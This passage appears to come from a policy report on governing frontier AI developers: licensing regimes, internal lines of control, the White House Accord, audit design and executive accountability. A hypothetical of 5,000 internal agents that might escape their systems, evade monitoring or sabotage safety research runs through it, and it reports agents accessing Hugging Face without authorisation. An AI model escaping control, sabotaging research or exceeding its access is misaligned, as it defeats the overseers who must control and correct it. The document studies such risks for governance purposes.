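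The filing for generative AI is much more demanding. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot or image generator capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment as well as file its algorithm. In practice, the company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and national officials review the application before the service opens to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should show that it has a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and that at least 90 percent of a sample of its model's answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. Many of these questions concern political content.

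Translators usually render the official Chinese term for this as "filing" or "record-filing", but Hadfield is right to call it licensing, because an authority examines the service and a company that does not satisfy the authority cannot launch. The name of a scheme is therefore a poor guide to how it works. American pesticide "registration" also works like licensing, since the Environmental Protection Agency must find that a product will not have unreasonable effects on the environment before registering it.

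| Scheme | What the company supplies | When | What officials judge | Can they stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Identity, offices, owners and contacts | Before operating in the state, then at least every two years | Nothing about safety | The act gives DIGIT no such power |
| Hadfield's proposed registry | Computing, data, size, tests and known risks | Before deployment | Nothing at first | Yes, by suspending registration |
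| EU notification | Evidence about the model's size and, if disputed, its risk | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or knowing it will | Whether the model poses systemic risk | Yes, after the event |
| Chinese algorithm filing | Provider, type of algorithm and a self-assessment | Within ten working days of launch | Formally, whether the papers are complete | They can cancel a dishonest filing |
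| Chinese generative AI filing | Security assessment and test results | Before public launch | Whether the service passes | Yes, by withholding approval |

### What a licensing authority would judge

Regulators could license individual AI models, after deciding whether each is safe enough to release, or license companies, after deciding whether they are fit to build such models at all. Nuclear and banking regulators have long experience of licensing companies.

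In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses a company to run a particular nuclear site and attaches 36 standard conditions. The last requires the company to keep adequate money and staff for safe operation and to control changes to its own organisation. Before it merges two departments or cuts a team, the company must classify the proposal by its importance for safety and, where appropriate, send the regulator a written justification. British nuclear law treats a reorganisation somewhat like an alteration to the reactor. An AI developer under such a condition could not quietly abolish the team that guards against theft or sabotage.

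When organisers apply for a US national bank charter, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency considers whether the proposed directors and managers are competent and have relevant experience, and whether the bank will have enough capital, can expect to make a profit and will operate safely. The bank may not open until it has met the regulator's conditions. For the first few years, the regulator often requires the bank to seek approval before departing significantly from its business plan.

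An AI authority could similarly ask whether the company can protect its model from a capable thief, whether anyone has the power to stop a launch and has ever used it, whether the safety staff have the computing power they need for their tests, and whether the company has told the truth about earlier incidents. Licensing the company is attractive mainly because officials could answer most of these questions without predicting what the next model will do.

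An AI inspector would have less evidence to rely on than a nuclear inspector or a bank examiner. A nuclear inspector can check a staffing plan against the plant's safety case, a detailed written argument that the plant is safe. A bank examiner can use capital ratios and the records of thousands of failed banks. An AI inspector would have no established figure for how many security engineers a developer needs or how long a test should last. In the early years, much would depend on the inspector's judgement, and companies refused a licence would have good reason to challenge that judgement in court.

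### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing was widely discussed in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican.

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), from universities, research groups and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* called on governments to develop safety standards, require registration and reporting so that regulators could see what was happening, and ensure that developers complied, possibly through licensing. It distinguished a licence to deploy a model, which a developer would earn by showing that it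 met the standards, from a licence to develop one. A development licence would matter if a model could be stolen, or could cause harm, before release.

They were more cautious about licensing than the later debate over their paper might suggest. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose a burden disproportionate to the danger, and that licensing would be justified only if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. They also acknowledged that companies might capture the regulator and that licensing could reduce competition.

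In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Most of these conditions concern how a company works, so the licence would have regulated companies as much as their models.

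Congress has not enacted such a system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size and to share the results of some safety tests, but they did not need permission. That duty ended with the order in January 2025. In September of that year, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty. The bill would not set up the licensing body that the senators had wanted two years before.

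### Whether New York's rule is a licence in effect

New York's Section 1428 opens like a licensing law, barring a large frontier developer from operating until it meets certain requirements, including paying a fee. That ban alone does not amount to licensing.

A developer only has to file a statement and pay to obtain the right to operate. New York's act gives DIGIT no grounds to refuse a complete and truthful statement, even from a developer with terrible security, and no power to suspend or revoke one because the company is dangerous. The same department already runs a stricter licensing system for cryptocurrency businesses. Under its virtual currency rules, it investigates an applicant's finances, experience, character and general fitness, and it can refuse, suspend or revoke the licence.

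The rule could be stronger in practice because the statement must contain all the information that DIGIT requires, in whatever form it prescribes, and the act lets the office adopt further reporting rules. DIGIT might ask for far more than names and addresses, and a developer that left those questions blank would arguably have no current statement. This would still only let DIGIT demand answers. Using it to reject bad answers would stretch the text a long way, and a court would probably object.

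Second, a judge might enforce the ban itself. A separate New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, and the RAISE Act leaves other remedies in place. If a developer refused to register for months, the attorney general could try to obtain an order against operating in the state, which would hurt the company much more than paying $1,000 a day. But the company could end the case by filing the form, so the order would compel registration without restraining an unsafe developer that had registered.

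The rule is registration, backed by a ban that a company can lift by itself. New York may go further. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that Hochul was considering emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing that developers use. Licensing auditors would not by itself amount to licensing developers, but a power to limit a company's computing would come much closer, because officials would then decide how far its work could go.

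### Objections to both instruments

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the best-known criticism, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argues that a rule can miss its goal, or reach it by damaging something else the public values. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, who proposed the national registry with Hadfield, also co-wrote this paper, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and opponents of regulation.

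"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" questions whether governments can define what belongs on a register and make good use of the information they collect. The first doubt applies more to a register of models, which developers keep altering, than to New York's register of companies. The second is more serious, because Christie Lawrence and Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier found that many federal agencies failed to publish the lists of their own AI uses that an executive order required. Agencies that struggle to list their own AI uses may not do much better with information from private companies.

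Hadfield would answer that running a registry gives a government the expertise it lacks. Officials who read every developer's disclosures would gradually learn what is normal and notice anything unusual. I find this persuasive for the registry she proposed, which would collect detailed technical filings, but much less persuasive for New York's.

Licensing depends even more on what officials know. They need a standard for judging applicants, and Guha and colleagues stress that researchers do not agree on how to test models for many of the dangers. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, which is why they put the development of standards first. A regulator that licenses companies can refuse a developer that cannot protect its model from theft, or that has lied about an incident, without knowing what the best possible developer looks like. Such a licence would stop only the worst applicants,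 but a state should want to stop them most.

Guha and colleagues also worry about competition. An established company can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays, and may welcome a licence that keeps others out. Altman's support for licensing made many people suspicious for this reason. A high threshold helps by exempting small firms, but a firm that grew past it would have to apply for its first licence just as it began to compete with the leaders.

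A new licensing body could also duplicate the work of existing agencies. This objection is fair for licences covering particular uses, since medical and financial regulators already oversee many of them. It is weaker for a licence covering frontier developers, because no American agency is generally responsible for checking whether they can protect their models or control them internally.

A licence also cannot bind people outside the state's reach. Hadfield's customer checks would pressure foreign developers that want legitimate business, but a criminal who downloads a model will not check whether it is registered.

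The hardest choice is when to start licensing, because a state that starts now will have to refuse companies on thin evidence, while waiting for undeniable proof of danger would mean hiring inspectors too late. New York has put a department that already licenses banks in charge of a simple register, which is a reasonable start if DIGIT uses the time to learn. Before DIGIT could judge a developer's fitness, it would have to decide how a well-run developer should be organised, starting with who can overrule the people who want to launch.

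## Required lines of control, from operating teams to the board

Banks, insurers and many other large companies settle that question with the three lines model. The teams that do the risky work form the first line and are responsible for controlling the risk. Separate risk and compliance staff form the second line. They set limits, check whether the operating teams keep to them, and object to decisions they think are unsafe. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two groups do their jobs, and they report to the board of directors instead of only to the chief executive. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, published the current version in 2020.

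People who have spent a year building something are often bad judges of whether it is ready, even if they are honest, so the company pays other people to question their judgment. These reviewers can also make mistakes or fail to raise concerns, so the company pays another group to check their work.

### One decision, from the research team to the board

Suppose the hypothetical incumbent with $80 billion in revenue has finished training a new model. Before any customer sees it, the head of research wants to run 5,000 copies inside the company for three months. They would work as software agents, writing code, starting experiments and using the internal network with little supervision. They might escape the systems they are meant to work in, or quietly damage the safety research they are helping with.

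The head of research is responsible for this risk. Her team tests how good the model is at hacking and whether it tries to evade monitoring. The team also decides which systems the agents may reach and writes down what behaviour would lead the team to switch the agents off. She then submits the proposal.

The risk staff look for flaws in the team's proposal. They might notice that the team tested 50 agents at a time and now wants to run 5,000, and recommend starting with 500 and no internet access. The company has to decide in advance what happens if the head of research rejects their recommendation. If the risk staff have a veto, she must persuade them. Otherwise, the chief executive decides, and the board should hear about the objection as well as the decision.

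Internal auditors have no vote on whether the agents start, because otherwise they would later audit a decision they had helped make. A few weeks into the run, they would check that the proposal described the tests truthfully, that the logs record what the agents do, and that the off switch works. They would also check whether the risk staff saw the test results before the start date.

The board committee gets a few pages containing the proposal, the objection, the chief executive's answer and any serious audit findings that remain open. It can tell management to delay the run, shrink it or cancel it. Once the agents are running, a committee is far too slow to stop them, so the engineer on duty needs the authority to do so at any hour without asking anyone. The committee should find out afterwards why the engineer had to stop them.

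### How the arrangement fails

In this example, the risk staff, the head of research and the chief executive may all own shares in the company, so they would all gain if the 5,000 agents sped up its research. The chief executive, who wants the run, also sets the risk staff's budget. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's warning that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Risk staff would have the same difficulty.

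The same person may also be responsible for both making decisions and challenging them, although someone who has already approved a training run is badly placed to object to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw the policy that governed them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the May 2025 version of that policy whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

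Information can reach the board too late. Many boards meet about once a quarter, so a three-month internal run could start and finish between two meetings. The facts behind an approval also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If a committee had approved security limits in September using August's facts, those facts would have been out of date by its December meeting.

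The committee may also lack technical knowledge. Directors who have run retailers or law firms cannot easily tell a rigorous test from a weak one, so they depend on summaries by the managers they supervise. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau, to show how far a company's practice can depart from its written policies. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it did not patch vulnerabilities it knew about, and attackers used them. A director with technical experience would help, as would a budget for the committee to hire its own adviser.

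Having several groups of checkers can make each one less careful, because each assumes that another will catch the problem. Many banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had all three lines of control. A law that only requires these groups to exist would not catch any of these failures.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

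They begin with internal controls, which belong to the operating teams. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to make sure that its models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. That promise followed an incident in July, when a large number of AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, without authorisation (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

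Each company must also empower an internal team to ensure that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. The three lines model keeps these two jobs separate. A team that does both will later have to judge repairs it was responsible for. The clause also does not make the team independent of management.

An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore hires its own auditor, and two auditors could apply quite different tests to similar models.

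Finally, each company designates an independent committee of its board. The committee receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is the most specific structural requirement in the Accord, though the clause does not define "independent". It also does not mention any power to stop a launch, but a board can usually overrule its managers without such a provision.

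The larger gap is that neither the internal team nor the external evaluator has to decide whether the intended controls are strong enough for the model. Both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". In the incumbent's case, both could truthfully report that the logs and the off switch work, even as 5,000 agents started on the basis of a test with 50. The Accord provides for operators, checkers and a board committee, but it gives nobody the risk staff's job of objecting to the decision itself.

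The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, that commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are, and that it does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. It might acquire some legal force indirectly through the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and is already investigating several AI companies. The commission would have a fairly simple case against a developer that advertised an independent safety committee and did not have one.

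CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would introduce the internal controls, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and by the same date the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Auditors hired in December will have no agreed minimum to audit against until the end of January. The board commitment is the weakest, although convening a committee is much easier than building controls on a frontier model.

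The Accord's signatories accepted in its text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. So far, legislators have mostly taken other routes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several federal bills on frontier safety, of which the FRONTIER Act comes closest to codifying the Accord's steps. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, before the Accord, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The Accord gives no one outside the company that power. But as Crowell & Moring describes them, neither this bill nor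 the others would require a board committee or an internal checking team.

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force created on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, around the beginning of February 2027. By then the administration should know whether the companies kept to their dates, which would be useful evidence for anyone who wants to turn the Accord into law.

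### The European Code of Practice

The closest match to the three lines model is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign still have to meet the act's duties and demonstrate compliance by other means.

Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to decide who oversees its management of systemic risk, who owns the risk, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance, meaning evidence that the whole process is adequate. The signatory divides these tasks among its board, its executives, its operating teams and any internal or external auditors it has. The assurance must reach the board or a similar independent body.

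The Code therefore fixes the tasks but lets each company choose a structure that suits its size and complexity. It also describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which a board committee oversees the process and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not be in charge of research or products. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance, supported by an audit function. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement.

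Describing a safe option is a clever way to write such a rule, because a company can keep an unusual structure if it can defend it, while a company that wants legal certainty will copy the option described. The Code is also more precise than the Accord about separating the executive who monitors from the executives who build. It leaves open whether the monitoring executive can block a decision or only object to it, which would matter a great deal for the 5,000 agents. It also requires companies to resource these roles. Without that requirement, the monitoring executive might be one person with too little time for the job.

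### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

The three American states do not prescribe lines of control. They require each large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it sets up internal governance practices to make sure that it carries out its own safety processes. In California, the framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

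None of this requires a committee, a risk team or an auditor. The incumbent could probably comply by writing that its chief executive makes such decisions after consulting whichever colleagues he thinks useful, if that was true. Readers would at least learn how weak the arrangement was, and investors, journalists or legislators might press for a better one.

California's disclosure requirement is stronger than it first appears, because a developer must also follow the framework it publishes. The developer chooses its own structure and can change the framework later, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If its framework requires risk staff to approve any large internal run, the developer must get their approval or publicly change the framework.

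This rewards vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate review" is much harder to break than a promise of a standing committee with a veto. Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and that nobody yet knows what would count as violating a framework under California's act. In an early sign of how companies respond, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 that Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its older voluntary policy, so they scored the older policy.

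### China's ethics committees

China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require an organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, people with knowledge of ethics or law, both men and women, and somebody from outside the organisation.

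The committee reviews a project before it begins and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. Approval requires the votes of two thirds of the members present, and the committee then follows up on the project, normally at least once a year. Outside experts convened by the authorities must also review some kinds of work, such as algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 the industry ministry consulted on an AI-specific version of the measures.

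A Chinese counterpart of the incumbent might therefore need a committee's vote before starting its first agent, which none of the Western instruments require. Unlike a board risk committee, though, this committee considers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as whether people can control a system, so it must divide its attention between catastrophic risk and other concerns. The organisation also chooses most of the members from its own staff, and they face the same pressures as any risk team when the chief executive wants to move quickly.

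| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it prescribes | Who could stop the 5,000 agents from starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | A structure in outline: a checking team, an external evaluator and an independent board committee | Nobody in particular, beyond the board's ordinary powers |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Four responsibilities, in a structure of the company's choosing, with one arrangement that counts as sufficient | Whoever the company chooses |
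| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Disclosure of the company's own governance practices | Whoever the framework names, if anybody |
| Chinese ethics measures | Organisations doing ethically sensitive research | A committee with a set minimum membership | The committee, where the measures apply |

### What developers had put in writing by 2025

If most developers already had these structures, requiring them would change little. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one following the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 10 percent if it barely acknowledged it, and up to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Wording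 such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median score for risk governance was 20 percent. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest score, 7 percent, and Anthropic had the highest, 49 percent. A company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 75 percent. The gap between that score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of risk management the researchers examined. They suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas nobody has finished working out how to measure the risks of frontier AI. That makes the low scores harder to excuse, because companies can set up risk committees without any scientific advance.

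| What the framework should contain | How most companies scored | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | Ten of twelve scored 50 percent or more | 75 percent, six companies |
| A management committee dedicated to risk | Median of 0 percent | 90 percent, G42 |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | Seven scored 10 percent or less | 50 percent, three companies |
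| A central team that coordinates risk management | Median of 0 percent | 50 percent, Nvidia |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Seven scored 0 percent | 50 percent, Microsoft |
| A board committee that oversees risk | Nine scored 10 percent or less | 90 percent, OpenAI and Naver |

Most of these companies had written down how they would decide whether to proceed with a model, but few had given anyone the job of challenging those decisions. Only G42, an Emirati company, had a dedicated management risk committee, made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The researchers disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which received the only high score on this criterion.

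OpenAI's arrangement came closest to the path the incumbent's proposal would take. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on a model and made recommendations to the company's leaders, who could also decide without it. A safety committee of the board could demand information and reverse a decision. If the advisory group had objected to the 5,000 agents, the leaders could have started them anyway, and the board committee's ability to intervene in time would have depended on how soon it heard about the decision.

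All of these scores are for documents, and the researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia scored 0 percent on internal audit, yet American stock exchanges require listed companies like these to have audit committees on their boards. Their frameworks lacked a commitment that auditors would look at AI risk. xAI, by contrast, had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, but then released a model, Grok 4, without the usual document reporting them.

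Companies also score points for making a commitment, however well or badly they designed it. A board committee with no understanding of AI could earn as many points as an expert one. Some of the documents have changed since the researchers assessed them, including Anthropic's policy, which has been rewritten. The study is good evidence that developers had promised few of these structures by 2025, but much weaker evidence about how they actually made decisions.

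### A design for internal audit

Only someone with access to a company's staff, systems and records can find out how it really makes decisions. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed how internal auditors could do this at a frontier developer. They based the design on professional auditing standards and experience in other industries, and it still needs to be tried at an AI company.

A chief audit executive would report to the board and propose a plan, typically for the next twelve months, that ranks parts of the company by risk. Once the board approved the plan, the auditors would examine the chosen areas, report what they found, and check later whether managers had fixed any problems. The profession's standards require auditors to reassess the risks behind the plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter.

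The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's decisions about it. For the incumbent's agents, auditing the model would mean checking whether the hacking tests reflected how the agents actually behave. Auditing the systems would mean trying the off switch and reading the logs. Auditing the decisions would mean asking who approved the run and what they knew at the time. Gomez and colleagues conclude that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date soonest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Decision audits are cheap and their findings stay valid longer, but they can miss a technical failure like the one at Equifax. Auditing all three is the most reliable option and the most expensive.

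The company must also choose who carries out its audits. Its own employees know how it operates and can stay inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An auditor who used to work on the safety team might have to audit controls that she designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer would have to share secrets with people who may also hope to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. A company can also change its approach later, as the British online bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024.

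Outside specialists may see little of the evidence. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This approach protects secrets and can expose gaps in the reasoning, but it is much less likely to reveal that an answer was wrong.

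The timing of audits is harder to get right. Companies across industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three models out of date before the next audit begins. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but a formal audit takes weeks and pulls engineers and safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the areas of highest risk or the aftermath of a serious incident. A rapid review could answer a narrower question in six to eight weeks, but that is still about half of the three months before a new model replaces the current one. Automated checks could raise an alarm much sooner, but they are expensive to build and someone has to audit them too.

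Auditors who can read the code, logs and test results will produce better findings than those who see only policies and organisation charts, but each extra person with access increases the risk that a model or its secrets will leak. The paper suggests giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in secure rooms, and limiting how long they can use the material. The most sensitive material might go only to the chief audit executive, in which case the board would have to rely on one person's judgement and independence.

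Gomez and colleagues also accept that auditing a model directly may not be feasible when a developer is changing it rapidly before release. Many internal deployments will involve such models. For the 5,000 agents, auditors would probably do best to focus on the access controls, the logs, the off switch, and whether anyone who objected to the run was properly heard.

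## Named senior officers and state conditions on corporate control

Suppose the incumbent's auditors find that the risk staff had not seen the hacking tests when the 5,000 agents started work. The head of research thought the chief executive's office had passed them on, and the chief executive assumed the risk staff had asked for them. The company can fix its procedure, but no one executive is accountable for the failure. A state can prevent this by making the company name the executive responsible. It can also set conditions on who controls the company, as California and Delaware did with OpenAI in 2025.

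### A chief risk officer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's middle option for AI developers, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, comes from banking. Federal Reserve rules require American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have one. The officer must have experience managing risk at a large company and must report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The largest of these companies must also set the officer's pay in a way that is consistent with the officer giving an objective view of the risks.

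At the incumbent, such an officer could raise an objection to the 5,000 agents directly with the board committee, without the chief executive's permission. But the chief executive would still have most of the power if they could fire the officer the following week. EU banking law therefore forbids large banks from removing their head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. A rule for AI developers would need a similar protection, along with a rule on pay.

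### What New York dropped and Illinois will audit

New York came close to requiring a named officer. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to name senior personnel in their safety protocols as responsible for compliance. In January 2026, *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) still listed this among the duties that would apply from 2027.

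The clause does not seem to have survived the March amendment, which replaced the safety protocols with a frontier AI framework modelled on California's. A developer may name an officer in its framework, but the wording does not require it to. The original clause was already weak, because "senior personnel" could mean a whole committee and the clause did not entitle these people to a budget or access to the board.

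From 2028, Illinois will require the outside auditor of a large frontier developer to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Because this covers empowerment as well as designation, an auditor could ask whether the officer has enough staff, sees test results before a launch, and has ever delayed anything. But DLA Piper notes that the act does not define "internal controls", so some auditors may check only that the job exists.

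Neither state's law makes the officer personally liable for doing the job badly.

### The British model

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise the people who had run the failed banks, because committees had taken the decisions and nobody could say whose job it had been to prevent the failure. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

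Before someone becomes a bank's chief executive, chief risk officer or head of internal audit, the bank must obtain a regulator's approval. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The regulators publish a list of responsibilities that each bank must assign to someone, and the bank keeps a map of who holds each one so that gaps show up before something goes wrong.

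If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. It can act against that manager if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator has to prove that she failed to take them. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but repealed that provision in 2016 before it took effect. The regulator can fine managers, censure them publicly, suspend them or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail also commits a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

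In April 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the platform.

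Under a similar rule for AI, the head of research's statement would make her responsible for models working inside the company. If the 5,000 agents broke into another firm's network, a regulator would ask what she knew when they started. She would have a decent defence if she had begun with 500, tested the off switch and read the risk staff's objections, but a poor one if she had ignored the objections and gone from 50 agents to 5,000 because the research was behind schedule.

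Deciding what counts as reasonable is the hard part, because an AI regulator would have as few standards and past cases to go on as a licensing inspector would. For some years the regulator could probably punish only obvious failures, such as hiding a bad test result from the risk staff, but that power would still be worth having.

Fines would also matter less than they do in banking. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares and options in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the company's IPO price of $83 that November, they were worth about $20 billion. Somebody that rich would care about a ban on running a frontier developer, but not about a fine the size of Abarca's.

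### Does personal liability make managers defensive?

Critics of personal liability expect managers to spend their time protecting themselves, by asking for legal advice they don't need, copying in more colleagues and minuting every conversation. Good candidates may refuse the job. This problem could be worst for safety posts, since the person most likely to notice a danger is also the easiest to blame for it. A founder could take the risky decision and leave the chief risk officer to face the penalty.

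Some of that paperwork is useful, though. An auditor would want a dated note of who objected to the 5,000 agents and why the chief executive went ahead. The British regime reduces the scapegoat problem by making the chief executive and the heads of the business answerable as well as the risk staff. The reasonable-steps test also protects a careful manager whose launch goes wrong.

British experience gives some support to both sides. Regulators there have publicly penalised few senior managers, so honest candidates have little to fear, but the same may be true of reckless ones. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved, although they were answering their own regulator. In July 2025 the government consulted on making the regime cheaper and approvals quicker while keeping senior managers personally responsible.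 AI regulators could sensibly start by penalising lying, concealment and plain disregard of a company's own rules, and leave harder judgements about conduct until the field has standards.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

A named officer still works for whoever controls the company. In OpenAI's case two states had a chance to influence who that would be.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later put its commercial work into a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of that business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. After she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed the company, it agreed to leave the non-profit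 in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a set of commitments. These commitments appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a longer memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

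The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds this power through special Class N shares. The company needs the non-profit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most other kinds of share that vote on directors. However, the memorandum lets the non-profit's board give up the Class N shares.

The same people can sit on the boards of both the non-profit and the company, which is the weak point of this arrangement. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two non-profit directors who were not also company directors. The rest may serve on both boards, with annual training on their separate duties. A director may therefore vote for an expensive launch at the company and then supervise it for the non-profit. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

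**Duties on safety.** The directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is probably the strongest term. If the 5,000 agents had been OpenAI's, no director could properly have argued that a delay would hurt the share price, but a director could still have argued that a less careful rival would take the lead, because that argument concerns the mission.

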